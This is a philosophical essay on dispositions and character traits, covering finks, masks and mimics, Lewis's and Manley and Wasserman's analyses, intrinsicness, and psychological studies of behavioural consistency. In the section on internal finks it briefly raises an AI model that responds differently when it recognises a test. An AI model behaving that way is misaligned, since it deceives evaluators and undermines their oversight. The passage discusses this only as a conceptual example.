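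Stephen Yablo's suggestion about mental events is more promising. He thought that a mental event may be a better candidate for the cause than its physical basis. If the bookkeeper's neural organisation had been slightly different but had still made her honest, she would still have confessed. Her honesty, not the exact details of N, therefore seems to be what mattered. Jennifer McKitrick reviewed several accounts of causal relevance and concluded that the most plausible ones give no clear reason to exclude dispositions.

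If all these replies fail, we would have to give up saying that honesty itself caused the confession. But we could still learn from the colleague's explanation that the cause was something in the bookkeeper that regularly makes her tell the truth, and not a threat or a slip of the tongue.

### Powers with no further basis

*Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye, 2023) treats dispositions as relatively uncontroversial and powers as hypothetical. Alexander Bird holds that all fundamental properties are powers. Brian Ellis and George Molnar think only some are, excluding spatial and temporal properties.

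Their best argument is about the electron, which has no known parts to ground its charge. Ellis and Lierse add that the way an electron interacts with fields and other particles is what makes it an electron. If they are right, an electron with different dispositions is impossible, whereas Armstrong would say that such an electron could exist under different laws.

Neil Williams has replied that the argument excludes only a basis that involves parts. An electron might still have a categorical property of its own that grounds its charge. Physicists would not find it, he says, because they can study particles only by bombarding them and seeing how they react. The reply shows that the argument is not conclusive, but it is not evidence that the electron has such a property, and Williams has to rely on metaphysical reasons for thinking so.

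Whoever is right, the argument has little bearing on human traits. It depends on the premise that the electron has no parts, whereas a person has billions of neurons connected in a particular way. Ellis and Lierse themselves accept that things often have their dispositions because of their internal structure. A person's honesty might still have no underlying property that produces it, but the electron argument doesn't make that more likely.

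Their paper is more helpful on what a basis can be like. The structure of a crystal involves more than the arrangement of its molecules, though it looks like a good example of a categorical property. If the molecules in a glass of water happened to fall into a cubic lattice for an instant, the water would not be crystalline, because the molecules would not be bonded in the right way, and bonding has to do with how molecules act on each other. Similarly, if two people differ in mathematical ability, some further difference must explain it, but that could be a difference in another ability, such as recognising patterns. The basis of a person's honesty could likewise be what she wants and believes.

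### Desires, beliefs and abilities

Alston developed a view of this kind for the concepts of desire, belief and ability, which fall outside his T-concepts. He calls these concepts purposive-cognitive and holds that a theory gives them their meaning. In that theory, a desire for a goal is a state that produces a tendency to perform an action when combined with the belief that the action would help achieve the goal. When combined with the belief that one has achieved the goal, it produces a tendency to feel elated.

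A tendency leads to action only if nothing interferes. Alston describes someone who wants both to go to a party and to finish a paper. One desire gives him a tendency to walk to the garage and the other a tendency to walk to the study. He can't do both, and going halfway would satisfy neither desire, so he does whichever he has the stronger tendency to do.

A desire might be strong and yet rarely show in action. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the bookkeeper's desire not to mislead people gives her a tendency of strength 6 to speak up whenever she believes that silence would mislead a client. Her wish to avoid awkward conversations usually gives her a tendency of strength 2 to say nothing, so she speaks. Then the firm comes close to collapse, and fear for her job raises the second tendency to 9. She now keeps quiet month after month, although her desire not to mislead anyone is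 as strong as ever. She would also keep quiet if she didn't notice that her silence was misleading, because the desire gives her no tendency to speak up without that belief.

Alston also distinguishes between activated and latent desires. An activated desire is at work now, as hunger is before lunch, and it usually passes. A latent desire is a standing liability to acquire activated desires of a certain kind, and it can last for years. When we describe someone's personality by saying he has a strong desire to dominate, we mean a latent desire. It leads him to act only if it becomes active, combines with a suitable belief and produces a tendency that outweighs the others.

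We therefore cannot test for such a desire just by counting actions. Alston compares the claim that a bar is magnetic with the claim that an atom has a free electron in its outer shell. The first implies by itself that certain movements will occur under certain conditions, whereas the second implies nothing observable until we add a theory about how atoms behave. The danger is that a psychologist could explain away any awkward result by supposing that a rival desire was stronger. Alston's definitions partly limit this. If the bookkeeper really wants not to mislead people, she should be pleased to find that a client has understood the true position after all. If she never shows any such pleasure, even when she has nothing to lose, the claim that she has the desire looks much less plausible.

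At least some trait words seem to cover both a source of behaviour, such as a latent desire, and the behaviour itself. Some traits do seem to need no outward expression. Fileva gives the example of a secret racist, who may never say or do anything racist. But other traits involve more than a desire. A single desire for dominance can make one person aggressive and another manipulative, so aggressiveness and manipulativeness cannot both be identical with that desire. Fileva also argues that some trait words imply success, since a humorous person has to make people laugh and not just try to. Similarly, it would be natural to say that the bookkeeper wanted to be honest during the bad year at her firm but was not.

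### The charge of empty explanation

In a play by Molière, a character explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. Critics of dispositional explanation think that "she told the truth because she is honest" is no better an explanation. They argue that if "honest" means "disposed to tell the truth", then the connection between her honesty and her telling the truth is a matter of meaning and so cannot be causal.

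This last step is a mistake, because whether one thing causes another does not depend on how we describe them. If a match caused a fire, we can call the match "the thing that caused the fire". Saying that the thing that caused the fire caused it is then trivial, but the match still caused the fire.

The answer in the play doesn't explain how opium works, but it would be a reasonable answer to a different question. If a patient fell asleep during a lecture, it would help to know that she had taken something that makes people sleepy, because we might otherwise think the lecture was the cause. In a similar example from Fileva, your co-worker Jill always frowns at you, and you learn that she is simply unfriendly. You still don't know why she is unfriendly, but you know that her frowning has nothing to do with you.

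Fileva thinks traits also explain why people act on some reasons and not others. Abe finds a wallet with $200 in it and returns it to its owner. He had reasons both to return it and to keep the money, and either choice would have been rational. Saying that he returned it because he is honest explains why he acted on the first reason and not the second. If Abe had picked up his own missing wallet, nobody would look for a trait to explain it. This account fits honesty and loyalty well, but it fits traits such as nervousness less well, since nobody has a reason for doing things nervously, as Fileva acknowledges.

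Ryle could accept much of this, but Fileva's example of Jill shows what the basis view adds. When we cite a trait to explain why Jill frowns at you, we mean that the same thing about her makes her frown at you, at bank accountants and at baristas. It would be absurd to say that she frowns at you because she frowns at them. The explanation could be false, for instance if she disliked you and was merely tired whenever she met the others, so it is not empty. But it is incomplete until someone finds out what that thing about her is.

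### Whether traits underlie beliefs and desires or consist of them

The philosopher Christian Miller agrees that it is not very helpful to explain a man's compassionate acts by saying that he is compassionate. Miller thinks we have to say what the man's compassion consists in, which is a cluster of dispositions to form particular beliefs and desires. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* calls this position reductivism. On a reductivist account, a woman called Krista is aggressive because she is disposed to believe, for example, that force gets results and that it is all right to fight someone who teases her. The paper defends the opposite view, that she is disposed to form these beliefs because she is aggressive. It calls the question of which comes first the Grounding Question.

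The paper's main argument against reductivism is a dilemma. A reductivist has to explain why certain dispositions make up honesty and not, say, compassion. The explanation is circular if it mentions honesty, and there will be counterexamples if it doesn't. One counterexample, about temperance, comes from John Cassian, who met a hermit in the Egyptian desert known for strict fasting. The hermit had already eaten with six visitors that day out of hospitality, and he urged Cassian to eat more. The hermit was still temperate, although a list of dispositions for temperance would probably include stopping after a moderate meal.

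The paper also tests Miller's own account of generosity. One of his requirements is that generous acts go beyond what morality demands. But Mother Teresa believed that God had commanded her to serve the poor, so she did not think of her work as optional, and it would be odd to deny that she was generous. Mrs Jellyby, in Dickens's *Bleak House*, devotes herself to good causes in Africa while her own children go hungry. According to the paper, she meets all of Miller's conditions but no reader would call her generous.

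The charge of circularity is unconvincing. We need to know what a chess set is to say which pieces belong in it, but the set still consists of its pieces. Similarly, a reductivist can use the meaning of "honesty" to decide which dispositions make up honesty without supposing that the trait is anything more than those dispositions.

The counterexamples are a stronger objection, at least to the particular lists they concern, but it is less clear that they count against every possible list. The paper explains the hermit's conduct by his goal of keeping control over his appetites, which he can pursue by fasting one day and eating politely with guests another. But a standing goal of this kind seems very similar to one of Alston's latent desires, and a reductivist could add it to the list.

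If so, the two sides are closer than they seem, and the remaining question is whether a trait comes from one broad goal or from many narrow dispositions. The answer makes a practical difference. Suppose a friend persuades Krista that teasing is no reason to fight. If her aggression is a collection of separate beliefs and desires, she has lost one of them and may become a little less aggressive. If it comes from a general wish to get the better of people, she will probably find something else to fight about.

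## When trait and behaviour come apart

If Krista goes a year without a fight, she may have become less aggressive, or something may have kept her aggression from showing. A profile theorist can tell these possibilities apart by asking what she would have done in situations that never arose. But philosophers have described cases in which even what a thing would do is a poor guide to its dispositions.

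The cases are meant to refute the proposal that a disposition amounts to a single "would" statement. This is the **simple conditional analysis**, which Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

*x* is disposed to M when C if and only if *x* would M if C.

Here C is the stimulus and M is the manifestation.

### Finks, masks and mimics

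C. B. Martin's 1994 counterexample concerns an electrical wire, which counts as live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. Current would flow if a conductor touched this wire, so the simple analysis implies that the wire is live now, but it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. That wire is live even though current would not flow if a conductor touched it.

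Imagine a timid recruit whose sergeant would make him brave by shouting at him as soon as the firing starts. The recruit would stand his ground if the enemy attacked, but he is not brave while he sits in the barracks. The sergeant is a fink because he changes the disposition when the stimulus arrives.

A mask prevents a disposition from manifesting without removing it. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird discuss a fragile glass inside packing material. The glass would not break if something hit it, because the packing would absorb the blow, but it is still fragile. Shyness can similarly mask friendliness. A newcomer to an office might like people and hope they will talk to her, but freeze instead of responding warmly whenever a colleague says hello. Yet most people who got to know her would call her friendly but shy.

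In the standard example of a mimic, a man known as the Hater of Styrofoam hears the distinctive sound of a styrofoam dish being struck, then comes and tears the dish apart. When he is nearby, the dish would end up broken if struck, but styrofoam isn't fragile. The bookkeeper who is truthful only because she fears the auditors is a human equivalent. While they are watching, she would tell the truth even if she could gain by lying, but she isn't honest.

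These human cases differ from the physical ones in that what keeps the trait from showing is at least partly inside the person. The packing is outside the glass, but the newcomer's shyness is part of her, as is the bookkeeper's fear of the auditors, even though the auditors themselves are not.

Such cases are not freakish. People pack fragile things all the time, and Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that an electro-fink working in reverse could be a fast circuit-breaker. He also answers an objection about timing. The objection is that if the stimulus takes a moment to remove the disposition, both are present for that moment and the manifestation ought to occur. If the stimulus removes it instantly, the case is so unfamiliar that our intuitions about it may be unreliable. Lewis replies that a disposition often takes time to manifest. Current has to flow for a while to electrocute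 someone, and vexation has to build up before a man loses his temper. If something removes the disposition partway through, the process stops, so instant causation isn't required.

### Holding the basis fixed

Lewis concludes that the simple analysis is false and tries to repair it. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass as it is, but would cast a spell to make it unbreakable as soon as anything struck it. The glass has a structure, B, that would combine with a blow to cause breaking if B lasted, but the spell would remove it. Lewis therefore asks what would happen if the glass were struck and kept B.

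His full analysis is that *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has at *t* some intrinsic property B that meets the following condition. For some later time *t*′, if *s* happened to *x* at *t* and *x* kept B until *t*′, then *s* and B would together cause *x* to give *r*, and B would be everything that *x* contributed to the cause. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings, such as a glass's structure.

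Each part of the condition is needed. If B did not have to help cause the response, a tough blue glass that a sorcerer would make fragile on impact would already count as fragile, because it would break and still be blue. Now suppose a glass needs both B and a further property, B′, to break, and it has only B but would gain B′ on impact. If B only had to be part of what the glass contributed, this glass would count as fragile too, because B would help cause the breaking, although the glass is not yet fragile. We also could not imagine the glass staying exactly as it is in every respect. Lewis notes that such a glass could not bend or vibrate, so it could not break.

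The analysis gives the right results for finks. The dead wire has no property that would combine with the touch of a conductor to make current flow, since the device would have to supply one. Similarly, the recruit has no resolve of his own that would make him stand his ground.

Masks and mimics remain a problem for the analysis. The packed glass would keep its structure and still not break, and the newcomer would go on liking people and still freeze, so the analysis implies that neither has the relevant disposition. It also implies that the styrofoam dish is disposed to break, because its structure helps produce the sound that brings the Hater. Similarly, it implies that the bookkeeper is disposed to tell the truth, because her fear and the temptation would together make her do so while the auditors watched.

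Lewis thought that masks and mimics only show that we have to be careful about which stimulus and response a particular word involves. A poison, for example, is more accurately defined as something disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote. In the same way, the packed glass is disposed to break on impact without packing. As for the dish, he suggested that a fragile thing has to break by a certain direct and standard process, which does not include being torn up by an angry man. Other concepts do not require this. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections, which then cause death.

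Trait words seem to differ in the same way. Telling the truth out of fear of the auditors doesn't count as honesty, but a man who arrives on time every day because he dreads his manager is still punctual. The profile view looks natural for traits like punctuality, where we care mostly about what someone does. When we also care about why they do it, as with honesty, the account has to include the source of the behaviour, either as part of the trait or as part of the description of the response.

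Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of strategies for defending conditional analyses against masks and mimics, and concluded that none would save Lewis's. Some fail, and the rest threaten to make his amendments redundant. For example, if we can add "without packing" to the stimulus, we can also add "without sorcerers", and then we no longer need to suppose that the glass keeps B.

Even so, the amendments add a basis to the account of what it is to have a disposition, and this can distinguish things whose profiles are identical. Lewis describes a glass that has one basis for fragility and would swap it for another when struck. The glass would break, but its breaking would not be a manifestation of the fragility it had beforehand. A second glass that would keep its original basis might respond in exactly the same way to every possible blow, so on the profile view the two would not differ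 in fragility. Similarly, a clerk who usually returns overpayments out of respect for his customers might lose that respect as soon as a large sum was at stake, and return the money because he feared disgrace. It would be a mistake to rely on his respect for customers, even though he would return the money.

### Counting possible cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that conditional analyses have five further problems even if they can avoid finks and masks. One is the problem of Achilles' heels, which Vetter (2011) describes in detail in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* Suppose we try to avoid masks by specifying the stimulus very precisely, for example as a fall of one metre, on Earth, through air of a certain density, onto a surface of a certain hardness. A sturdy concrete block might break only if it landed on one particular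 corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force. If those were the conditions we had specified, the block would wrongly count as fragile. Similarly, a fragile crystal glass might survive exactly one kind of fall, and if we had specified that fall, the glass would wrongly count as not fragile. People have Achilles' heels too. A brave firefighter may be terrified of spiders, and a coward may be fearless around dogs.

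A single conditional also cannot represent degrees. It is either true or false that a glass would break in certain conditions, but one glass can be more fragile than another, and one person braver than another. Manley and Wasserman propose instead that *x* is disposed to M when C if and only if *x* would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a way for C to happen, specified in every detail that could causally affect the result.

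This proposal handles the physical examples without mentioning any property B. The packed glass is fragile because it has no packing in most possible cases where something hits it. The dish isn't fragile, because the Hater is absent from most such cases. The dead wire isn't live, because few wires have an electro-fink attached. The proposal is a version of the profile view, because it only summarises what would happen across possible situations.

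It works less neatly for people. The cases have to vary a thing's surroundings but keep its own nature much the same. Otherwise a steel bar might count as fragile because it would break if it were made of glass. So the newcomer is shy in every case. If she freezes with everyone except a few old friends, she responds warmly in only a small proportion of cases, and whether she counts as friendly depends on how small a proportion is enough. Similarly, whether the bookkeeper counts as honest depends on how many of the possible situations that tempt her also involve auditors.

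The following table shows what each analysis implies if we leave the stimulus and the response in their simple form.

| Case | Ordinary verdict | Simple analysis | Lewis | Manley and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire with electro-fink | Not live | Live | Not live | Not live |
| Timid recruit with sergeant | Not brave | Brave | Not brave | Not brave, if the sergeant is absent from enough cases |
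| Packed glass | Fragile | Not fragile | Not fragile | Fragile |
| Shy newcomer | Friendly | Not friendly | Not friendly | Depends on the proportion required |
| Dish near the Hater | Not fragile | Fragile | Fragile | Not fragile |
| Bookkeeper who fears auditors | Not honest | Honest | Honest | Not honest, if enough cases have no auditors |

### How to weigh infinitely many cases

In the last column, we assume that we can say what proportion of cases is of a given kind. When a test has three kinds of situation, we can give each a weight and take an average. But there are infinitely many ways to hit a glass. If it would break in infinitely many of them and survive in infinitely many others, counting will not give us a proportion. We could typically pair the cases in which it survives one-to-one with the cases in which it breaks, with none left over, even if it would survive only the gentlest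 blows.

We therefore need a rule for weighing ranges of cases, which mathematicians call a measure, and the answer depends on which measure we choose. Suppose possible bribes range from $1 to $100,000, and a customs officer would refuse any bribe up to $10,000 and accept anything larger.

- If every range of, say, $1,000 has the same weight, he refuses 10% of the possible bribes.
- If every tenfold increase has the same weight, so that the range from $1 to $10 counts as much as the range from $10,000 to $100,000, he refuses 80% of them, because four of the five ranges are below his limit.

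Both ways of weighing seem reasonable, and they describe the same officer. We could instead weigh each bribe by how likely he is to be offered it, but then moving to a port with poor smugglers would make him more honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we would need a non-arbitrary standard that ordinary speakers could somehow grasp, since they use words like "fragile" well.

Vetter raises a different problem about chance. Suppose a plate has a 99% chance of breaking in any fall. On the usual theory of conditionals, there is no particular fall in which the plate would break, because in each one it might not, yet the plate is obviously fragile. The same problem would arise for a person who is very likely, but never certain, to tell the truth.

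Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably" in such cases. Vetter objects that we would then need two thresholds, one for how probable breaking must be in a given case and one for how many such cases there must be. On one reading, we would also be describing a disposition to have a high chance of breaking rather than a disposition to break. She prefers to make each case so specific that it includes the whole history of the world, including whether the plate breaks, so that we need only the threshold for the number of cases. A profile can also describe the plate by assigning a 0.99 probability of breaking to every fall, but we would still have to weigh the situations to say how fragile the plate is overall.

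Vetter is also unhappy with the word "suitable". A man may be disposed to become violent in the evening even if he would do so on only a third of evenings, while a fragile glass might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. But some dispositions have no particular stimulus. A loquacious person talks when happy or sad, in company or alone, so every situation is a relevant case. If fragility is like this, a fragile glass may break in less than 1% of cases, because they include all the situations in which it sits safely in a cupboard. A suitable proportion could therefore be almost anything, and we can't tell from the analysis what it has to be suitable for. This is partly why Vetter proposes defining dispositions by their manifestations alone.

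Her complaint is serious if we want to know what "disposed" means, but it matters less if we want to know what to expect from Fred. We can then drop the word and say that he would become violent on about a third of evenings, as long as we say which evenings we are counting.

### Defending the simple analysis

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen think the simple analysis is correct. According to Choi, the packed glass is not disposed to break on impact, but it is disposed to break on impact without packing, and the simple analysis gives the right result for both dispositions. Similarly, the dish near the Hater is disposed to break on impact, but not on impact in the Hater's absence. Choi would therefore accept what the simple analysis implies about the basic dispositions in the table, but would deny that "fragile" names one of them. On his view, "fragile" refers to a more complicated disposition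 whose stimulus excludes finks, masks and mimics.

The defence has the advantage of treating all the counterexamples alike, whereas Lewis needs different devices for different ones. It also does not mention a basis. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek similarly distinguishes ordinary ascriptions, such as "the glass is fragile", from statements that specify a stimulus and a response. He agrees that the familiar cases do not refute the simple analysis, but he thinks other cases do.

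The main difficulty is to say exactly what the stimulus excludes. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that Choi needs a complete list of the factors that could interfere with fragility, and notes that he calls this a hard problem. If we replace the list with "anything that stops a fragile thing from breaking", the account becomes circular, because it uses the concept of fragility to explain fragility. Gundersen holds that a conditional need only be true in standard conditions, or in conditions sufficiently like the actual ones. The same paper objects that he does not specify these conditions, and that specifying them could make his account circular too.

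We could say that the newcomer would respond warmly to a greeting if nothing got in the way, and count her shyness as something that gets in the way. But suppose a second newcomer is cold to everyone because she dislikes people. We do not want to say that she is friendly too and that her dislike is getting in the way. We can tell the two women apart only because we already have some idea of what friendliness is.

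This is a problem for anyone who hoped to explain dispositions entirely in terms of conditionals, but less of one for a profile theorist like Schwitzgebel, who relies on practised judgement to decide which deviations to excuse. He is explaining what friendliness consists in to people who already have the concept. But he has to admit that we could not tell from a list of her responses alone that the newcomer is friendly.

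### Whether dispositions are intrinsic

Lewis answers this kind of defence with his principle that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that things exactly alike in themselves have the same dispositions. The sorcerer's glass is exactly like the others from its production line. Those glasses are certainly disposed to break on impact, so the sorcerer's glass must be too, even though it would not break if struck. On the simple analysis, the sorcerer could change the glass's dispositions just by deciding to protect it.

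Lewis also gives an example without a sorcerer. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is neither, so anyone who messes with Willie will regret it. Lewis thinks the disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother, even though we might call Willie dangerous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this principle also causes trouble for Lewis. To deal with masks, he suggests that the packed glass is disposed to break on impact without packing, which lets him deny that it is disposed to break on impact. But an unpacked glass exactly like it is surely disposed to break on impact, so by his own principle the packed one must be too.

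In her thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic. If we build a fortress around something vulnerable, it stops being vulnerable, although the thing itself has not changed. Her other examples include weight, visibility and recognisability.

One reply is that such examples misdescribe the disposition. Shoemaker's key may never have had a disposition to open his front door, only one to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps when he changes the lock. McKitrick rejects this reply. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* disputes her definition of a disposition and proposes another, on which a disposition is a matter of how an object would interact with another object under a certain condition. It argues that Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, favours this definition. Someone who accepted it might say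 that the houses inside the fortress are still just as disposed to burn, since the walls only keep torches away from them.

Both descriptions can be useful. A general deciding whether to attack a town wants to know how vulnerable it is with its walls standing, and a builder wants to know whether its houses would burn if fire reached them. It therefore seems unlikely that all dispositional words work in the same way.

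For each trait, we have to ask whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic. Honesty seems intrinsic. If it were extrinsic, a firm could change whether its bookkeeper was honest by hiring or dismissing an auditor. It is more natural to say that hiring an auditor makes it safe to employ someone who isn't honest. With AI models, the answer also depends on what we ascribe the trait to, since a filter's effects could be intrinsic to the deployed system but extrinsic to the weights.

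### Finks inside the bearer

If Choi is right, dispositions differ from categorical properties such as shape because a disposition, even an intrinsic one, cannot have a fink inside its bearer. A fink is something that would remove a property when the property is tested. Choi imagines a triangle with a built-in property that would turn it into a rectangle if anyone started to count its corners. It is clearly a triangle until then. He compares it with an object that has the structure of a fragile glass and a further property that would destroy that structure on impact. In his view, this object is not fragile.

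Handfield (2008), in *Unfinkable dispositions*, develops the idea by asking how a thing would respond in ideal conditions, where the actual laws of nature hold and nothing outside the thing interferes, though something inside it may. Handfield admits that this falls short of a satisfying analysis, and several philosophers, including Bird, reject the view that internal finks are impossible. Lewis accepts that they are possible. He thinks that a glass like the one Choi describes would be disposed both to break and not to break on impact, and that it would lose only the disposition to break when something hit it.

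Human traits give some support to each side. A man may seem modest but become conceited as soon as anyone praises him. It sounds wrong to say that he is modest except when people praise him, since how someone takes praise is a large part of modesty. Choi's verdict seems right here. An AI model that responds differently when it recognises a test raises the same question, because its ability to recognise the test is internal to it.

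But if nothing inside the bearer could mask a disposition either, the shy newcomer wouldn't be friendly, which seems wrong. This may be because friendliness is multi-track. Her shyness stops her from answering a greeting, but not from being pleased by it, writing the person a kind message later or worrying about a colleague who looks unwell. These are signs of a friendliness that her shyness masks. We would have much less reason to call her friendly if friendliness could show only in response to greetings. Similarly, if the man thought little of his achievements whenever he was alone, we might hesitate to say that he wasn't modest at all.

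A profile theorist can count these signs as part of her friendliness, and a basis theorist can treat them as evidence that she likes people and would still like them if she got over her shyness.

### A trait that has never shown itself

The newcomer's friendliness shows in some ways and not in others. A trait that has never shown itself at all is a harder case. Alvarez thinks that a character trait, unlike fragility, must have shown itself to some degree, though thoughts and feelings count as well as actions.

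Alvarez also thinks that finding a trait's basis in someone would not be enough to show that they have the trait. Suppose neuroscientists found a brain structure that all generous people share, and then found it in a man who had never shown any generosity, even in his thoughts. On Alvarez's view, he would have something in common with generous people but would not yet be generous. With glass, by contrast, finding the right structure would be enough for us to call it fragile before anyone touched it.

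The way we talk gives her some support. We say that a new glass is fragile, but we tend to say that an untried recruit *would be* brave, or that we expect him to turn out brave. This is not strong evidence, though, since we may talk this way only because we don't know what the recruit will do. We can inspect a glass, or at least compare it with thousands of others, but we usually have no check that reliable for a recruit.

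Richard Brandt thought that a person might have a trait but live such a sheltered life that she never had occasion to show it. The castaway who has never met anyone to share her food with is an extreme example. Alvarez can reply that a sheltered life still leaves room for thoughts and feelings. A generous woman who has never met anyone in need may be moved by a story about a famine and wish she could help. Those reactions would show her generosity, so she would not be a counterexample. If she heard many such stories and was never moved, we would begin to doubt that she was generous.

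Miller's example of an untested hero is harder to deal with in this way. Heroism calls for great danger, and most people never face it. It seems possible that one of them is still heroic and would run into a burning house if people were trapped inside. Alvarez can again point to thoughts and feelings, or to smaller acts of courage. But if the person has shown none of these, she has to say that he lacks the trait even though he would act heroically.

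This makes it hard to explain a person's first brave act by his courage. Suppose the man runs into his neighbour's burning house. We would naturally say that he did it because he was brave. But if he had no courage until it first showed itself, it was not already there to make him go in, though it might help to explain later rescues. Alvarez could reply that he felt the urge to help before he moved, so his courage had already begun to show itself. But then we can ask whether his courage explains the urge. She could also follow Ryle and say that explaining an act by a trait means placing it in a pattern, so the first act has no such explanation until the pattern exists. That is consistent, but it gives up the idea that something lasting in the man, already there before the fire, explains why he went in when the other neighbours stayed outside.

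Alvarez's view also conflicts with the thesis that dispositions are intrinsic, at least if traits are dispositions. Suppose an exact copy of a brave veteran came into existence a second ago and has not yet thought or felt anything. On the principle Lewis defends, the copy has all the veteran's dispositions. On Alvarez's view, it has none of his character, because it lacks his past. Someone who shares her view could therefore deny that traits are dispositions of the ordinary kind. Otherwise, it seems better to say that the copy is brave, although its bravery has not yet been tested.

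What we can say about a trait before any test therefore depends on which view we accept. On both the profile view and the basis view, the untested man can already be brave, just as the castaway could already be generous, but to have good reason to believe it we would need evidence such as how he behaves in lesser dangers or how people like him have behaved in fires. If his bravery is an underlying property, we might in principle also discover it directly, as an engineer can tell that a new bridge is strong by examining its structure, although nobody knows what to look for in the man. Alvarez would let us call him brave only if his courage has already shown itself, even if only in his thoughts.

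On her view, we can still predict what he will do. A fire brigade choosing between two recruits who have never seen a fire can judge which is more likely to enter a burning building, and it can use the same evidence whether or not either recruit already counts as brave.

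## What studies of human consistency show

A fire brigade that judges untried recruits by how they behave in lesser dangers assumes that people are fairly consistent from one danger to another. Psychologists have tested assumptions like this since the 1920s, usually by correlating people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. The correlation is 1 if people who show more of a behaviour in the first situation show proportionately more of it in the second, and 0 if no straight-line rule based on the first helps to predict the second.

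### Honesty in schoolchildren

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the best-known early study in 1928. As Croom reports in *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* (2015), they gave 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control to 10,865 children aged 8 to 16 from 23 American communities. Some tests were in the classroom and others at home, at play or during athletics. In one, children had to trace a maze with their eyes closed, which was so difficult that a high score meant a child had peeked. The average correlation between any two tests was about .20.

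The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* exaggerates this as no correlation across situations. Suppose half the children cheat on each of two tests and the tests correlate at .23, the figure Croom gives for the altruism tests. Then 61.5% of the children who cheat on the first test also cheat on the second, compared with 38.5% of the others. Using the first test to predict who will cheat on the second would be better than chance, but wrong for 38.5% of the children.

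Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation". Croom rightly objects that the situation alone cannot explain why some children behaved more honestly than others in the same situation. But a difference on a single test might be due to a child's mood that morning. The small positive correlation between tests is better evidence of a lasting difference between children, because a passing mood would not usually affect tests on different days.

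Croom also warns against generalising from children to adults, since other studies suggest that adults behave more consistently. One of the studies he cites followed 270 students through four years of college and found that their personality scores kept much the same rank order. This finding shows stability over time but doesn't show consistency across situations.

Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence on adults and children in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and started a dispute that lasted for decades. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlations of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding when they used questionnaires to predict behaviour. Later writers often quote .30 as the limit on consistency across situations, but a questionnaire can fail to predict behaviour for reasons other than inconsistency. Alston notes that a trait measure might not predict college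 grades because most students lack the trait, because the measure is poor, or because the trait has little to do with grades. Hartshorne and May's results are easier to interpret because the researchers compared samples of children's behaviour with one another and did not rely on what the children said about themselves.

### Why averages are steadier than single acts

Critics of Mischel replied that a single act is a poor measure of anything. Suppose we give children *k* tests of honesty and add up the results. The reliability of the total is the correlation we would expect between it and the total from another *k* tests of the same sort. If each test has a variance of 1 and correlates with every other test at *r*, the covariance between the two totals is *k*²*r*, because each of the *k* tests in one set pairs with each of the *k* tests in the other. The variance of each total is *k* + *k*(*k*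 − 1)*r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For nine tests that correlate at .23, the reliability of the total is 2.07 / 2.84, or about .73. The total is more reliable than any one test because what the tests have in common adds up, while accidents such as a headache or a lucky guess tend to cancel out. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a psychology textbook, compares this to pupils measuring a distance by laying metre sticks end to end. Gaps in some places and overlaps in others partly offset each other.

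The same assumptions also imply how well the total would predict one further test.

| Number of tests | Reliability of the total | Correlation of the total with one further test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 5 | .60 | .37 |
| 9 | .73 | .41 |
| 25 | .88 | .45 |
| 100 | .97 | .47 |

However many tests we add, the correlation in the last column never rises above the square root of .23, about .48. A child's total on a hundred tests would be nearly the same on another hundred, but it would account for less than a quarter of the variation between children on a single further test. Averages can therefore be stable even when single acts are hard to predict.

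Hartshorne and May's own data show the benefit of combining tests. Croom reports that when they combined five measures of altruism, the total correlated at .61 with the children's reputations. By the formula, the total of five such measures has a reliability of only .60, so even a perfect measure of altruism should correlate with it at no more than about .77. Teachers and classmates also agreed closely about which children were altruistic, with a correlation of .81. But they all knew the children mainly from school, so they may have agreed only about how the children behaved there.

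Seymour Epstein's 1979 research made aggregation central to the dispute. He had people keep daily records of their behaviour and feelings, and found that one day poorly predicted another but that averages over many days were very stable. *Person-Situation Debate*, an encyclopedia entry, lists this among the findings that established lasting differences in how people generally behave.

But averaging over days is different from averaging over situations. In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake published a study of conscientiousness among 63 students at Carleton College, using 19 kinds of behaviour such as getting to class on time and keeping a tidy room. When they averaged over repeated observations, the correlation between earlier and later measures of the same behaviour rose from about .29 to about .65, but the correlation between different behaviours rose only from about .08 to about .13. If a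 student hands in every essay on time but never tidies his room, watching him for longer makes us surer of both facts, but his behaviour still differs between the two situations.

A total can also be reliable when consistency is very weak. If behaviours correlate at only .13, the formula implies that a battery of 18 would have a reliability of .73, the same as a battery of nine that correlate at .23. We therefore cannot tell from a battery's reliability alone how strongly its behaviours correlate.

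### Doris and the experiments on helping

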